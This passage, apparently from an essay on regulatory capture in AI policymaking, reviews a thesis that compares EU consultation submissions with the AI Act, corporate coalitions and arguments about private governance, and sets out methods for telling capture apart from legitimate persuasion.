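In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog (*Bietti & Bellon on Technological Capture*, 2026), Elettra Bietti and Anne Bellon argue that public institutions increasingly depend on technology companies, whose control over information and digital infrastructure gives them a new way to shape law. A ministry that runs its services on a company's cloud has a reason to avoid a dispute with that company, regardless of who sits on its advisory groups.

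### What business did not get

About half of the EU's expert group came from business, but the EU still adopted a binding law. *What Survives Legalisation?* (Lake, 2026), a master's thesis at Leiden University, offers an explanation for the gap between submissions and the final Act that does not depend on lobbying.

Lake studied 326 of the 440 position papers that organisations submitted to the Commission's White Paper consultation in 2020. Lake used fixed rules to sort sentences by theme, such as innovation, fundamental rights or oversight. On average, about 9 per cent of the sentences in a paper matched a theme. Lake then grouped papers with a similar mix of themes into six clusters, analysed the White Paper and the final AI Act in the same way, and used cosine similarity to measure how close each cluster was to each text. This measure is highest when the themes appear in the same proportions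 in both texts.

The clusters only partly matched the type of organisation. Companies and business associations wrote about 70 per cent of the papers in a cluster that stressed proportionality and legal certainty, and NGOs wrote 43.5 per cent of the papers in one that stressed rights. But the largest cluster, on standards, certification and administration, included papers from companies, universities, NGOs and public authorities.

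All of these views were further from the Act than from the White Paper. The difference was largest for the clusters focused on industry and innovation, smallest for the technical cluster, and in between for the rights cluster. Lake attributes this to the demands of legal drafting, since a law has to state who must do what and who will check. A request for human oversight of high-risk systems can become an article, but a wish for European leadership in AI, or for AI that serves society, cannot easily become one, whoever expresses it.

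This is evidence against the idea that rich companies got the law they asked for, but three features of the method weaken it. First, the themes record what a paper discusses more than which side it takes. A company that wants voluntary certification and a union that wants mandatory certification may both look close to an Act that covers certification at length. Second, Lake focuses on the change in similarity, so a cluster could lose the most similarity and still end up closer to the Act than the others. Third, almost any law devotes more space to procedures than the discussion paper that preceded it, so part of the result was to be expected.

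The method would also miss much of what lobbyists work on. One of Wei and colleagues' interviewees described companies trying to widen the AI Act's exemption for open-source models and to raise the amount of computing power above which a model counts as advanced. Raising that threshold could free several companies from the strictest duties without changing the share of the Act devoted to any theme. Lake acknowledges that the thesis does not reconstruct the decisions behind the Act and so cannot establish what caused the pattern.

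Case studies may also be limited by the period they cover. The Act passed in 2024 after years of public debate, and companies lost the argument over whether to have a binding law. The Code of Practice and the Omnibus came afterwards, and both softened or delayed some of the law's requirements. A study that ends when parliament votes will therefore tend to underestimate industry influence, while one that covers only the later stages will leave out the companies' failure to prevent a binding law.

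### Companies against companies, and other interests

Some businesses also feel excluded from AI policy. Mills (2026), in *JPMorgan, GM, Pfizer want bigger say in AI policy*, reported in November on a new coalition of seven large US companies that use AI: JPMorgan Chase, General Motors, Pfizer, FedEx, GE Aerospace, John Deere and United Airlines. The companies argue that officials in Washington have left them out of policy discussions, which have mainly involved AI developers and other technology companies. JPMorgan Chase is already powerful, and the companies' complaint is also a way to ask for more influence.

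Businesses that use AI models complain that developers have to report incidents to regulators but not to them. If a model were suddenly shut down because of a safety problem, a company that had built it into a critical system could face new risks. These businesses therefore have an interest in more duties for developers, including a duty to share information. Wei and colleagues' interviewees had worried instead that developers would push duties onto businesses using AI. An expert group with six developers and one with six banks and airlines would have the same share of industry members, but could disagree about who should be liable when a system fails.

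Dean Ball argues in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that AI companies may not be the main threat to an AI regulator's independence. AI could damage the business of lawyers, teachers, doctors, banks and media companies, giving them reason to press a central regulator for protection. Ball adds that in recent decades technology companies have rarely lobbied for rules that keep out competitors, though large ones have often used existing rules to their advantage.

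If Ball is right, groups outside the AI industry could, like the firms in Stigler's theory, obtain rules that are too strict. Suppose a government asks a panel to advise on AI that gives legal advice, and seven of its ten members represent lawyers. The panel might recommend a binding law that lets only qualified lawyers use such a system. Campaigners worried about unsafe AI might welcome the law, but people who cannot afford a lawyer would lose a cheap alternative.

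Ball argues against a central regulator, and the paper's title indicates private regulation as the alternative. But Wei and colleagues warn that companies can capture the auditors and standards bodies that check AI systems much as they capture public agencies, partly because auditors attend the same events as the companies and may lack independence. Dickinson, who is also wary of new AI statutes, thinks the risk of capture is greatest where technology changes fast, companies know more than regulators and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three conditions apply to AI whether the regulator is public or private.

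### Telling capture from persuasion

An official who changes a rule after meeting a company may have learned something true, struck a bargain, followed a minister's instructions or given in to pressure. Evidence that the company had access to the official would exist in all four cases, so it does little to show which one occurred.

The fact that companies had the most meetings can be weak evidence that they captured a code, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 30 per cent chance of capture, then learns that companies had more meetings than anyone else. Suppose also that this happens in 90 per cent of captured processes and in 70 per cent of ordinary ones, since companies hold much of the technical knowledge and employ most of the lobbyists either way. The odds of capture start at 30 to 70 and grow by a factor of 90/70, so the probability rises only to about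 36 per cent.

Now suppose the researcher finds instead that officials deleted a safeguard that only the companies opposed, shortly after a private meeting and without giving a reason. If that happens in 40 per cent of captured processes and 5 per cent of ordinary ones, the odds of capture grow eightfold and its probability rises to about 77 per cent. Nobody knows the real percentages, but writing down estimates will help a researcher see which facts are worth looking for.

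To judge a company's influence, researchers need to know which of its requests officials rejected. Investigators who obtain lobby papers naturally quote the requests that officials granted, but a company that got five of the fifty changes it asked for looks much less powerful than one that got forty-five. Researchers also need to know what everyone else asked for, because officials may have made a change that both a company and a consumer group wanted.

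One way to judge whether a company persuaded officials with a good argument is to see whether the argument survives a check by someone with no stake in it. Suppose a developer says that a required safety test is unworkable. If a university laboratory tries the test and also can't get it to work, the developer persuaded the officials with a good argument. If the laboratory runs the test without trouble and the officials still drop the requirement, persuasion is a less likely explanation, though the officials may not have known about the result.

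Researchers should also choose their standard for the public interest before they look at the outcome, as Carpenter and Moss recommend. The aims legislators wrote into a law are a convenient standard because the critics did not invent them. The table applies these ideas to the two EU cases.

| Question | Code of Practice | Digital Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Did companies have access that others lacked? | Campaigners and commentators report separate meetings and early sight of drafts | Business had most of the speaking slots in Dublin; no full impact assessment preceded the proposal |
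| Did the text move their way? | Partly: human rights protections became optional, but copyright measures remained | Partly: some duties came later or became lighter, but lawmakers added restrictions on deepfakes |
| Did it move away from the law's stated aims? | Yes on fundamental rights, if the critics describe the drafts correctly | Disputed; Berjon argues that many of the data provisions would |
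| Could something else explain the change? | Pressure from the US government; the need for signatures | The Commission's own campaign for simpler rules; Ireland's dependence on company taxes |

Neither case meets the strict test. The Code comes closer, because the critics can point to a specific safeguard, a paper in which a company attacked an earlier draft, and a law whose aims the change seems to contradict. They would still need to show that the companies asked for that change and that the drafters made it because they asked.

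Governments could make such cases easier to judge by publishing every draft with a list of meetings and a short reason for each major change. Most of Wei and colleagues' interviewees doubted that transparency alone would curb industry influence, and one expected a duty to disclose lobbyists' meetings to be only slightly effective. But these records would give researchers better evidence than leaked papers. They would have to start early. One interviewee thought the period before officials write a proposal may matter most, because that is when they decide what the law will look like.
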